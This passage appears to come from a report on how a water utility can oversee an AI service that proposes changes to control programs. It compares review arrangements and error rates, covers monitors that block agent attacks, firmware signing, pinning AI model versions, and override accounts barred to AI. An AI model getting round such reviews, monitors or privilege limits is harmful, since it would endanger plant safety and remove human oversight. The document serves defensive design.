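0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%.

If the utility makes 40 changes a year and 2 of them are bad, the difference is large:

| Arrangement | Bad changes missed | One gets through about every |
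|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5 years |
| Two independent reviewers | 1% | 50 years |
| Second reviewer copies half the time | 5.5% | 9 years |

A weak second reviewer who works independently can add more protection than a good one who copies the first reviewer's verdict. If the first reviewer misses 10% of bad changes, and the second misses half but never looks at the first's verdict, the pair miss 5%.

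A second AI can make the same mistake as the first for the same reason, which is harder to see than direct copying. In *PLCWorld*, one system wrote both a control program and the properties used to check it. In the real sequence, a machine had to release a workpiece before the receiver could confirm that it had arrived. Both the program and the properties required the confirmation before the release, so the program passed its checks and then waited forever. Chen and colleagues had the model write the tests and the code in separate contexts, but they caution that the same misunderstanding can still appear in both.

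Using a model from another company may help, though both models could still misread an ambiguous request in the same way. The utility can test for shared errors by giving the second AI a set of bad changes that the first reviewer missed. If the second AI misses about 10% of them, it is close to independent, but if it misses 55%, it is no better than the reviewer who copies half the time.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance lets several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and requires a human's approval as well when the stakes are high. That seems right for a control program. A second AI is useful as a reviewer that can block a change but can't release one, because its errors then cause delays rather than safety problems. The human should record a verdict before seeing the AI's, so that they don't just copy it.

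Some of the checking can be done without AI. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. When it could block actions automatically, the share of attacks that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. If a request mentions only the night setpoint, a similar program at the utility could reject any change that alters the gate's limits or the alarm settings.

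### Signed firmware and updates to the AI service

Controllers that check digital signatures can reject firmware from unknown sources, but a valid signature doesn't show that the firmware is safe to run. CISA notes that attackers have compromised trusted vendors' software updates, and such an update could have a valid signature.

Where the signing key is kept matters as much as the signature. Later models of the controllers that Triton attacked can require signed programs, but ICS-CERT called this a stopgap at best because the certificates were on the programming workstation. An intruder on that workstation could sign a malicious program. At the utility, the second engineer should keep the key on a smart card and sign on a separate machine that displays the file's hash. CISA also recommends a second login factor for changes to firmware or control logic, and notes that many plants already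 use physical access as that factor.

The utility should test vendor updates on spare equipment before installing them. If it can't afford spare equipment, CISA suggests asking the vendor how it tested the update. A vendor's change, like anyone else's, should also take effect only after it has been released.

An update to the AI service is easy to overlook, because it may happen on the vendor's servers without any work at the plant. A new model can respond differently to the same readings. The contract should fix the model version, require notice of changes and let the utility return to the previous version. The utility could run the new version without command rights beside the old one for two weeks, on the same data, and compare their requests.

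How strict the review needs to be depends on what surrounds the service. A new model can reasonably get a lighter review if the command gate stays the same, because the worst command that can reach the pump also stays the same. An update that adds a tool or a credential changes what the service can reach, so it should go through the full procedure.

### Select-before-operate

Power systems have long used a release step for single commands. Under select-before-operate, a control centre first sends a message to select a circuit breaker, for example. The receiving device checks that the breaker is available, reserves it and replies. The centre then sends a second message to operate the breaker, and the device acts only if that message matches the selection and arrives within a set time.

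The procedure catches a garbled message or an operator's click on the wrong breaker. It is weak protection against a hostile sender, because the same account normally sends both messages. An AI service with that account can send both in a fraction of a second. To require two parties, the utility would have to let the service send only the first message and have an operator send the second. That is practical for a breaker that opens twice a year but not for a pump that changes speed every five minutes.

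### Delay and emergency override

A second review often adds less delay than expected, because many changes have to wait for a planned outage anyway. Delaying the cheap-electricity program by two days loses two days of savings, but the same delay to a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using could do much more harm. CISA advises plants to decide in advance how to speed up such urgent fixes. Up-to-date backups and documents make a fast change safer.

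A strict two-person rule is hard to apply in an emergency when only one person is on site. If the chlorine doser's new program starts overdosing at 3 a.m. and the second engineer doesn't answer the phone, the rule would prevent the operator from correcting the program.

Most emergencies require a command, though, and the operator can stop the doser from its own panel without anyone's release. Stopping it may send untreated water to the town, so the operator may then need to restore the previous program, which the rollback right lets one person do alone. Together, these two powers deal with the Sunday problem without letting anyone install new code alone.

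Some cases will remain, such as a failed valve that no earlier program can work around. For these, the utility could keep a sealed emergency account that lets one engineer install an unreviewed change. Using it should sound an alarm and notify a manager. After four hours, the system should repeatedly request a second person's approval. It should not automatically restore the old program, because doing so during an emergency could repeat the original failure.

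An attacker could also exploit an override like this by faking or causing an emergency. The account should work only from a machine inside the plant, with the mode key turned by hand, and should never have access to the safety system. No AI service should be able to use the account or declare the emergency that unlocks it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance supports both limits: agents should not change their own privileges, and the people who design or operate a system, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.
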